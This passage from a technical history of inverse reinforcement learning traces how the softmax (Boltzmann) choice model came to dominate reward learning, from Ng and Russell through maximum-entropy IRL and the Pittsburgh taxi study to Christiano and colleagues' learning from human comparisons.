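where the sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, no other action would on average take her somewhere better. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy. For a fixed policy V is a linear function of the rewards, so the observer has a list of linear inequalities with the rewards as unknowns.

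Inequalities of this kind have many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because it makes every policy equally good. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics for picking one, preferring rewards under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. That made the problem a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but the researchers chose to prefer wide margins rather than inferring that preference from the demonstrator's behavior.

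Mistakes cause a different difficulty. Suppose a driver has three routes home, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes. Over ten days she takes the 20-minute route eight times and the 25-minute route twice. An observer assumes that each minute of driving lowers her reward by w and wants to infer w. If she always chooses optimally, both routes she took must be best, so 20w = 25w and w = 0. Because of the two days on the 25-minute route, the observer has to conclude that she doesn't care how long the drive takes, even though she took the fastest route on the other eight.

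### Matching averages and demanding margins

Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption that the expert acts optimally. Their expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of what they called its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations differ by at most ε, the expected rewards also differ by at most ε, provided that the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more than 1. A program can therefore do as well as the expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, without learning the true weights.

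Their algorithm starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin has shrunk to ε. The learner then draws a policy at random from the list at the start of each run.

The driver's average trip is 21 minutes. If the algorithm starts from the 25-minute route, it ends with a mixture of 80% the 20-minute route and 20% the 25-minute route. If it starts from the 30-minute route, it ends with 90% the 20-minute route and 10% the 30-minute route, which she never used. Both mixtures average 21 minutes, so both satisfy the guarantee. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that imperfect demonstrations make mixtures necessary, and that the method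 offers no way to choose between them.

In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich proposed maximum-margin planning, which chooses weights so that the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin, with a penalty for each shortfall. If the only paths are the driver's two routes, the required margin is 1, and the faster route's reward exceeds the slower one's by d, then each day on the faster route adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − d) and each day on the slower one adds max(0, 1 + d). Without the extra penalty on large weights that such methods usually include, the total is smallest at d = 1 whether the driver favors the faster route by eight days to two, six to four, or 99 to one. The method identifies which route she prefers but not how strongly, and it doesn't give a probability that she will take the other route.

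Ziebart and colleagues, including Bagnell, wrote that maximum-margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They thought this was common, because people are imperfect and a planning program represents only part of what matters to them. The softmax can fit such behaviour. Odds of eight to two imply βd = log 4 = 1.39, odds of six to four imply 0.41, and odds of 99 to one imply 4.6. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much better the preferred route is, to the extent that the assumed link between frequency and reward is accurate.

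### Bayesian IRL and an easy distribution

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that demonstrations usually contain too little information to single out one reward function. In their example, an expert keeps returning to an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and she might value any one of them. They proposed starting with a prior probability for each reward function and updating it by Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of each observed action under each candidate reward.

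They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and that her policy doesn't change over time. As an example of what the first assumption rules out, they mentioned an epsilon-greedy policy, under which an agent explores by occasionally acting at random. This is close to the fixed rate of slips that would have explained many of the results on inverse planning, and Ramachandran and Amir excluded it by assumption without comparing it with anything. An expert who maximises reward picks the action with the highest Q*, the Q-value under the best possible policy from then on. So, they reasoned, the larger Q* is for an action, the likelier she is to choose it. They modelled this as

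P(s, a | R) = (1/Z) exp(αQ*(s, a, R))

where R is the reward function and α, which plays the part of β, is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Their stated reason for the exponential was that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Any increasing function would have satisfied the requirement that better actions be likelier, so the ease of working with it is the only part of this reason that favours the exponential.

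It is easy to see what they gained. Multiplying the probabilities of many observed actions amounts to adding their Q-values, and the posterior probability of a reward function becomes

P(R | observations) = (1/Z′) exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir compared this to a Boltzmann distribution with the summed Q-values as energy and 1/α as temperature.

They also treated Z′ as a constant that cancels when one compares two reward functions, which is a mistake if the formula is meant as a choice rule. The probabilities of the actions in a state must add to one under every reward function, so the divisor must be the sum of exp(αQ*(s, b, R)) over the available actions b, which changes with R. Taken literally, their formula makes the observations more probable whenever every reward rises by the same amount, although such a change affects no choice. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues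 described the model as an ordinary softmax over actions.

The posterior has no convenient closed form, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts at a random point on a grid of possible reward functions and computes the best policy there. Then it picks a neighbouring point at random. If the current policy is not the best one for that point, the algorithm updates it with a few rounds of a standard planning method, which takes much less computation than planning from scratch. It always moves to the new point if the posterior is higher there, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the long run, the points it visits are distributed according to the posterior. Their average can be used to choose a policy, because the best policy for the average reward function also has the smallest expected loss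 over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a uniform prior over sufficiently small rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrations from two simulated agents and none from people. One agent had stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither agent's errors came from the softmax noise that the method assumes, so the result suggests that it tolerates some misspecification.

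Ramachandran and Amir also showed that their method generalises Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under the exponential model, given a prior that favours rewards near zero. This connection to an existing method may have made the softmax easier to adopt.

### A smooth policy for the sake of a gradient

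*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012), first presented at a conference in 2007 and posted online later, used the same formula for a different purpose. Neu and Szepesvári wanted a reward whose best policy reproduces the expert's. They measured the mismatch as the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, weighting each state by how often the expert visits it. They reduced this loss by gradient descent on the reward parameters θ.

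A strictly optimal policy makes that impossible, because small changes in θ usually leave the best action the same and the gradient is then zero. Neu and Szepesvári therefore required a smooth mapping from Q-values to policies that nearly always pick the best action. They called Boltzmann action selection "one possibility" and used it in their experiments. With π for the policy, its derivative is

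∂π(a|s)/∂θ = β π(a|s) [∂Q*(s, a)/∂θ − Σ π(b|s) ∂Q*(s, b)/∂θ]

An action becomes more likely when its Q-value rises faster than Q-values do on average under the policy. Q* has kinks where the best action switches, but Neu and Szepesvári proved that its derivative exists almost everywhere. They also showed that a program can compute the derivative by solving an equation much like the one for Q*.

They chose the Boltzmann policy to obtain gradients and did not claim that experts choose actions this way. They assumed an optimal expert, and the simulated experts in their grid experiments followed the optimal policy. When they evaluated a learned reward, they computed the optimal policy for it rather than the Boltzmann policy. The only other benefit they listed for the Boltzmann policy was that, because it never rules out an action, it forces a unique solution when the expert's policy is deterministic.

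The experiments tested robustness to badly described features. Neu and Szepesvári pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on scaling the features correctly, since a small mismatch in a feature matters a great deal if the expert gives that feature a large weight. When they added random noise to the features in a 10-by-10 grid, Abbeel and Ng's method had an error of 0.247, compared with 0.016 for the version of their own method that used natural gradients, which correct for how the reward is parameterised. The experiments didn't compare the softmax with another smooth mapping, so the improvement can only be attributed to the method as a whole.

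### Maximum entropy over paths

Ziebart and colleagues started from the ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method. They kept the requirement that the learner match the expert's feature counts. For a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ, and average counts f̃ in the demonstrations, this means

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

Many distributions over paths satisfy this condition. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), measures how spread out a distribution is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what one knows. They argued that any other choice would favor some paths over others in ways that the features do not imply.

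The exponential follows by calculus. To maximise entropy under constraints, add each constraint with a multiplier, θ for the feature counts and λ for the requirement that the probabilities add to one, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where the partition function Z(θ) now runs over all paths. The multipliers θ now act as reward weights, and θ·f_ζ is the path's total reward. There is no separate β because the size of θ does its work.

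For the driver, the only feature is minutes, and the constraint is an average of 21. The table compares her record with the two candidate solutions and the one the principle selects.

| | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ten days, also one feature-matching mixture | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The other feature-matching mixture | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
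| Maximum entropy | 0.826 | 0.147 | 0.026 | 0.54 |

In the maximum-entropy solution, the cost of a minute is 0.345. The solution does not reproduce her record, because it only has to match the average.

This argument for the exponential is more careful than the earlier ones, but it concerns what an observer should assume when she knows only certain averages. It doesn't show that people spread their choices as widely as those averages allow. The result also depends on which averages the observer chooses to match. If she also matched the average of the squared minutes, the exponent would contain a squared term, and the model would fit the driver's ten days more closely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another defence of the principle. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data,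 predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. This is a reason to predict cautiously, and it applies to any quantity, whether or not people produced it.

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's reward. But every mixture in the table has this guarantee, because it comes from matching feature counts.

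### How the computation works

Finding the maximum-entropy distribution is the same problem as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable under the exponential formula. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

which is the demonstrated feature counts minus those the model expects. With θ = 0 the model spreads the driver evenly over the three routes and expects 25 minutes, against 21 in the data. The gradient is −4, so the reward for a minute falls. Learning stops when the two averages agree.

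If actions have deterministic outcomes, the negative log-likelihood is convex, because θ·f̃ is linear in θ and log Z is convex. Models built on Q* lack this property because Q*, the value of the best continuation, is a maximum over many linear functions of the weights and appears in the log-likelihood both with a plus sign and inside the normalising term. Ziebart and colleagues listed convexity among the advantages of their approach and warned that the earlier probabilistic models could have several minima. But maximum-margin planning is also convex, so convexity alone can't explain the shift from margin methods to the softmax.

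What remains is the sum over paths, about a trillion of them for a 20-step walk with four moves at each step. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards and then forwards through the states:

1. Give the end of the journey the value Z = 1.
2. Working backwards, compute for each action the exponential of the reward multiplied by the Z of the state it leads to. Add these over the actions in a state to get that state's Z. If the outcome is random, average over the possible next states.
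3. Divide each action's value by its state's Z to get the probability of taking the action there.
4. Start with probability 1 at the origin and pass it forwards through these action probabilities, which gives the expected number of visits to each state.
5. Multiply the visits by each state's features and add up to get the expected feature counts in the gradient.

On an open grid, a 20-step walk can reach at most 841 squares, so the backward pass needs fewer than 70,000 terms instead of a trillion. This method works only if the map is known and has a manageable number of states. Researchers who later replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, or worked with continuous movements, had to handle Z in other ways.

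### Softmax over actions and softmax over paths

By 2008 researchers were using the softmax in two ways that can give different predictions for the same rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, and Neu and Szepesvári, applied it separately at each state, to the Q* values of the available actions. Ziebart and colleagues applied it once, to whole paths, and illustrated the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. At A, a driver either takes path 3 or heads for a junction where paths 1 and 2 split.

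The model over paths gives each of the three paths a probability of 1/3. The common reward cancels, so the backward pass can leave it out. Z is then 1 at B, 2 at the junction and 3 at A, so the driver heads for the junction with probability 2/3. The model over actions compares only the best continuation of each turn. These are equally good at A, so path 3 gets a probability of 1/2 and paths 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. The model over actions can give different probabilities for the drive back. If all three paths separate at B, each gets 1/3.

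The action model can also make a worse path the most likely one. If the reward of path 1 alone rises by 0.2, then at β = 1 the driver turns towards the junction with probability 0.55 and then picks path 1 with probability 0.55. This gives path 1 a probability of 0.30, while path 3, which is worse, has 0.45. The path model gives path 1 the highest probability, 0.38, and the others 0.31 each. Researchers who label sequences of words had already seen this effect and called it label bias. Ziebart and colleagues considered it undesirable for IRL, because the behaviour with the highest reward may not be the most probable and equally good behaviours can have different probabilities.

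The action model's split of 50, 25 and 25% can also be defended. It matches the common-sense answer for a commuter choosing between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, the case in which Debreu's example discredited 1/3 each. If paths 1 and 2 share nearly all their length and differ only in which side of a square they pass, a driver who is indifferent between the two main roads should take path 3 half the time. If the two paths have little in common, 1/3 each is more plausible. The path model treats every path as a separate option no matter how much it overlaps with others, so it predicts more traffic through a district with many small detours than the district's merits justify. The action model avoids this only when similar paths happen to begin with the same turn.

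### Random outcomes, and a bus superintendent

Ziebart and colleagues derived their formula for actions with deterministic outcomes. To extend it to random outcomes, they multiplied the exponential of each path's reward by the probabilities of the path's transitions. They described this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

The assumption fails when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Gleave and Toyer give an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route or try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. If each reward is counted once, without discounting, the safe route has weight e, the lucky shortcut has weight e/2, and the unlucky shortcut has almost none. The model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of about 1/3, even though its expected reward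 is −49.5. In effect, it treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome, with log 2 subtracted from the reward. An observer using this model would have trouble explaining why a cautious person avoids the shortcut.

In 2010 Ziebart replaced the entropy of the whole path with causal entropy, which adds up the entropies of the action choices alone, each given only what the agent knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it leads to three equations:

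Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are ordinary planning equations with the maximum over actions replaced by a soft maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The crucial change from 2008 is in the first line, which averages the next states' values. The earlier backward pass averaged the exponentials of those values, so a few very good outcomes dominated the average. The shortcut now has a Q-value of −49.5, against 1 for the safe route, and its probability drops to about 10⁻²². The two methods agree when outcomes are certain, because there is nothing to average.

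The economist John Rust had published equations of this form in 1987. He studied Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin, and who had to decide each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust supposed that every option carried an extra cost or benefit that Zurcher could see and the economist could not, drawn independently each month from the Gumbel distribution. Zurcher picks the option with the highest total, taking the future into account. The expected value of the best option is then

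E[max (Q(s, a) + εₐ)] = log Σ exp Q(s, a) + 0.577

which is the soft maximum plus a constant that has no effect on choices. As in McFadden's work, the Gumbel assumption removed integrals that would have been very hard to compute. But Rust's Zurcher never makes a mistake. Gleave and Toyer describe the agent in the 2010 model as someone who gets a bonus for randomising, which lets the observer treat poor actions as random errors. The same equations therefore describe a perfect planner with private information and a fallible one without any.

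If reward may depend freely on state and action, the softmax can fit any behaviour in a single environment, provided every action has some chance of occurring. For any numbers V(s), the reward r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] satisfies the three equations and reproduces the behaviour exactly. A good fit therefore proves little about the choice rule, and one number per state remains undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised this ambiguity and showed that one can remove it, up to a constant, by observing behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. To test the choice rule itself, a researcher has to restrict the reward, for example to a few features, or measure it independently.

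### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues did restrict the reward, which depended on 22 features of a path, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They also used real human behaviour, collecting GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The map had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions at intersections.

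The traces yielded about 13,000 trips. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model received the origin and destination of a test trip and predicted the route. The table shows the share of the distance common to the predicted and actual routes, the share of trips in which this overlap was at least 90%, and the average log probability of the drivers' paths.

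| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at 90% | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Softmax over actions, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

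Maximum entropy did significantly better than every other model on each measure. In an earlier abstract in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had claimed that the method was more robust to noise than maximum-margin planning. The 3.5-percentage-point gap between the two methods is consistent with that claim.

The first two columns mainly test the weights that each method learned, though, and hardly test the shape of the noise. Under the maximum-entropy model, the most likely path is the one with the highest reward, and this would still be true if another increasing function replaced the exponential. When the action model predicts its highest-reward path, label bias no longer affects the prediction, and the model's 1.49-point deficit in distance shrinks by 0.44 points. The remaining deficit presumably comes from worse weights.

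Only the log probability tests the distribution. The difference of 1.06 means the path model made a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the action model did. Ziebart and colleagues describe the measure as covering training paths in their text but withheld paths in their table caption, so it is unclear which they used. They also fitted the path model within a smaller class of reasonably good paths to save time. If they computed its log probabilities within that class too, the probability was divided among fewer paths, which would have inflated the path model's advantage.

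Both of the models with a log probability are softmax models. The study is evidence that probabilities over whole paths describe taxi routes better than probabilities over single turns, and that both predict routes better than the margin-based model. It didn't test a model with normal noise, a fixed error rate or correlation between overlapping routes, so it can't show that the exponential describes drivers' choices better than another curve would. It still improved on the maze experiments by using routes that people had driven, because the maze participants only judged paths that researchers had drawn.

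Given the first part of a trip, Ziebart and colleagues also used the fitted model and Bayes' rule to infer which of five destinations the driver was heading for. A route that starts westward is an inefficient way to reach the eastern destinations, so their probability falls. Baker and colleagues had attributed the same kind of inference to people watching a mouse in a maze.

### Several routes to one formula

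In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) wrote of this period that the first researchers assumed optimal demonstrators, and that "a number of simultaneous works, with different motivations" then converged on the Boltzmann distribution. The works they list extend to 2018, so "simultaneous" fits only the earliest, which include those by Baker and colleagues, Ramachandran and Amir, and Ziebart and colleagues.

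The reference lists of those early papers support the account. Ramachandran and Amir, Neu and Szepesvári, and Ziebart and colleagues all left out Luce, McFadden, and Baker and colleagues. Ziebart and colleagues did cite the other two IRL papers, but mainly to criticise them. The IRL researchers' agreement on the formula is better evidence that it was convenient than that it was accurate, because they had not measured how people choose before they settled on it.

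## Neural reward functions and pairwise comparisons, 2010 to 2020

In the early 2010s, IRL researchers began to give convenience as an explicit reason for using the softmax. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun used the maximum-entropy model to learn from human demonstrations, which they noted are rarely optimal. They called the model "convenient for IRL, because its likelihood is differentiable". Their other reason was that a complete noisy policy determines the reward uniquely, which can hold only if the reward depends on the state alone, as theirs did.

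Levine and colleagues needed derivatives because they had dropped the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible function by assuming that states with similar features have similar rewards. Its kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades as each feature changes, and they learned the kernel's settings together with the rewards. One of their test worlds was a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. A square had a positive reward if it was within three squares of the first colour and two of the second, and a negative reward if it was near only the first. No weighted sum of the features can express this rule. With 16 or more example paths, the new method consistently found rewards that worked as well as the true one, and it outperformed ordinary maximum-entropy IRL throughout.

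When the kernel's settings are unknown, the likelihood is generally not convex, so Levine and colleagues restarted the search from random points to avoid poor solutions. They kept the maximum-entropy model but gave up convexity, which Ziebart and colleagues had listed among the model's advantages three years earlier. Levine and colleagues took some of their demonstrations from people and generated others from the model itself, and the generated ones can't be used to test whether the model describes people.

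Also in 2011, Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied gradient methods to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian approach. Choi and Kim divided by the sum over available actions, which makes the formula a proper choice rule. They also objected to averaging over all reward functions consistent with the data, because the average can imply behaviour that contradicts the data. Their example is a chain of five states with a large reward at the right end and a small one at the left. The expert always heads right. An agent that followed the average reward would stay at the left end, while one that followed the single most probable reward would head right.

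Choi and Kim searched for the most probable reward by following the slope of the posterior, which exists almost everywhere. This finds only a local optimum unless the posterior has a suitable shape. They compared their method with the sampling method on 24-by-24 grids with 36 features, using simulated experts and giving both methods the correct prior. On average, the policy from their method fell short of the best possible value by 0.16, compared with 2.21 for the sampling method.

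Choi and Kim also proved that several earlier algorithms, including a version of maximum-margin planning, amount to finding the most probable reward if the likelihood is proportional to exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations. The logarithm of exp(βf) is βf, so maximising the probability is the same as maximising whatever objective the earlier researchers had chosen, and the exponential does not describe anyone's choices.

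Monica Babeş-Vroman, Michael Littman and others published a third method, maximum-likelihood IRL, in the same year. In her 2014 doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vroman explained that the Boltzmann rule makes the likelihood "(infinitely) differentiable", and added that other mappings could be used. She also described the rule as a model of human decision making and cited Luce's 1959 book, which the IRL papers of 2007 and 2008 had not cited.

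Vroman used the softmax inside the planning equations as well, replacing the value of the best action with the average of the Q-values weighted by the softmax probabilities. For two actions with Q-values of 0 and 2, the maximum is 2 and the soft maximum of the 2010 model is 2.13 at β = 1, while Vroman's average is 1.76. Her modelled expert therefore expects to make mistakes later, like the agent in the 2005 maze model. She noted that nobody had shown whether repeated planning with this average converges when there is no time limit. On a 16-by-16 grid with simulated experts, her method and Neu and Szepesvári's performed best of the seven she compared, given enough demonstrations.

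The likelihood also made the method easy to combine with others. When demonstrations came from several people with different aims, Vroman alternated between estimating which aim lay behind each demonstration and refitting a reward for each aim. This is a standard statistical procedure that requires the probability of the data. In another version, she calculated how to change each state's reward to make the demonstrations more likely, adjusted the rewards slightly in that direction, and fitted a regression model to the new values. Any regression method could be used, including neural networks.

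### Rewards computed by neural networks

Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues connected the two steps directly in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and argued that the maximum-entropy model suits this because its objective is fully differentiable in the network's weights, without approximations. If L is the average log-likelihood of a demonstration and w is one of the weights, the chain rule gives

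∂L/∂w = Σₛ [visits to s in the demonstrations − visits the model expects] × ∂r(s)/∂w

where both visit counts are averages per trip. If drivers cross a square 0.9 times per trip and the model expects 0.4, the difference of 0.5 pushes that square's reward up. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives in a neural network, then gives the change in each weight that would raise it. The bracket is the one that a maximum-entropy model with a weighted sum of features would use, so the researchers could change the reward function without changing the choice rule.

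With a neural reward function, the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Suppose, for example, that a very small network computes the difference in reward between two options as the product of two weights, w₁w₂, and the person prefers option 1. With β = 1, the loss is 0.31 when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. At the midpoint, where both weights are 0, the loss is 0.69. A convex function's value at a midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends. Researchers accepted non-convex losses for neural networks in general, and after 2015 convexity could no longer be a strong reason to prefer the softmax in this kind of work.

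The partition function caused more trouble, because the 2015 method still needed a known map with a manageable number of states to compute the expected visits. A robot arm moves continuously, so it has infinitely many possible trajectories. Vroman describes a 2012 method in which Levine and Koltun approximated the reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function, which makes the partition function tractable. Because the method considers only the reward's shape near each demonstration, it can learn from demonstrations that are better than similar trajectories, even if they are not the best overall.

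In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel estimated the partition function by importance sampling. They drew trajectories from a distribution q and averaged exp(reward)/q. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q.

| Probability of drawing each option | Estimate from drawing reward 0 | From reward 1 | From reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each | 3.0 | 8.2 | 22.2 |
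| 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7,389 |
| Softmax: 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

All three rows give the right answer on average, but a sampler that rarely finds the best option will almost always give an estimate that is far too low and, once in a thousand draws, one that is far too high. The ideal sampler is the softmax itself. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains that this is also the distribution the demonstrations would have under the true reward.

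*Guided Cost Learning* therefore alternates between two tasks. It adjusts the reward using the current estimate of the partition function, and it uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to earn a high reward while keeping its behaviour as varied as possible. This training brings q closer to the softmax. The new trajectories come from the physical robot. This method let Finn, Levine and Abbeel use neural rewards and continuous movements, but they now needed reinforcement learning to estimate the denominator of the choice rule.

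### Two options instead of a trillion

The partition function in the denominator is no longer hard to compute when a person compares two trajectories, because it has only two terms. Computing them requires no map, transition probabilities or sampling. The slope of the loss is the logistic slope described at the start of this history, and backpropagation passes it through the network as before.

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration that picks out one of the trillion possible paths of a 20-step walk can provide up to 40 bits. Researchers therefore need many more comparisons than demonstrations, but each comparison takes only a few seconds.

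A method for training neural networks on pairwise comparisons was available by 2005, when Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced RankNet for internet search in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. A neural network gives each result a score, and the logistic function of the difference between two scores gives the probability that one result should rank above the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network computing the strengths. Burges and colleagues described their loss as a "simple probabilistic cost function" and tested it on toy data and on data from a commercial search engine.

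In the same year Chu and Ghahramani, in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used the normal curve for comparisons. They assumed that each item has an underlying value and that a person sees it with independent normal noise of spread σ. The probability of preferring item 1 is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ((f₁ − f₂)/(√2 σ))

where f₁ and f₂ are the values and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the simplest version of Thurstone's model. *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, also by Chu and Ghahramani, used a generalisation of the same curve for ratings on an ordered scale. The two-item loss is differentiable, and it is convex in the values, so researchers who wanted these properties for comparisons were not forced to use the logistic. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) still builds on the 2005 work.

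Some reinforcement learning researchers first learned rewards from comparisons without a probability model. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), most methods that recovered a reward from comparisons treated each answer as a constraint. They required the preferred trajectory to have the higher reward and penalised violations. The earliest work the paper cites as applying the Boltzmann model to such comparisons dates from 2016.

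In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a Bayesian method that was an earlier exception to the constraint approach. They asked which of two short trajectories was better, and assumed that the answer depends on how close each comes to the behaviour of an unknown target policy. In their experiments, they simulated the answers by drawing them from their own model. Riad Akrour and colleagues, in papers from 2012 and 2014, asked people to compare whole trajectories. They worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and could treat reward as linear in hand-chosen features.

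### Learning a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this approach up to neural networks. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Few people, for example, could steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape through a backflip. They asked for comparisons because they had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

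Three processes run at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world and learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the reward that a neural network predicts. The program selects pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or says that she can't tell. The network is then fitted to all the answers so far, with ties counting half for each clip and "can't tell" answers left out. The model of the person is

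P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂))

where each sum adds up the predicted rewards r̂ over the steps of one clip. There is no β, so the network absorbs the rationality coefficient into the size of its rewards.

Adding up rewards is also an assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues noted that the formula's lack of discounting could be interpreted as assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens. The formula also implies that people judge longer clips more reliably. If one clip is better by 0.1 at each of 25 steps, the total difference is 2.5, and the formula predicts that a person will prefer it 92% of the time. Over 50 steps, the difference is 5 and the figure rises to 99%. In their experiments, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues did not check whether people's reliability grew as the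 formula predicts.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that the formula "follows the Bradley-Terry model" and is a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule, named after Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. They also compared rewards with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In Elo's system a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points. These references connected reward learning to the older literature on choice, but Christiano and colleagues gave no evidence that judgments of video clips follow the logistic curve.

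They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
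| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games |
| Hopper robot doing backflips | 900 | Learned to flip, land upright and repeat |
| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly learned, but changes of background confused the agent |

The last three behaviours had no reward function to compare with, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. Contractors gave most of the human feedback on the other tasks, averaging three to five seconds per question. On the robotics tasks, their answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, the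 agent trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

These results are strong evidence that comparisons can train a neural reward function, but weak evidence for the softmax. The program never made a mistake, so the method learned from answers without the noise that the formula describes. The contractors followed written instructions rather than their own wishes. For the Hopper robot, the first priority was that its centre move to the right, with height as a tie-breaker. Their errors show how well people apply a rule to a short video, which may have little to do with how they act on their own preferences.

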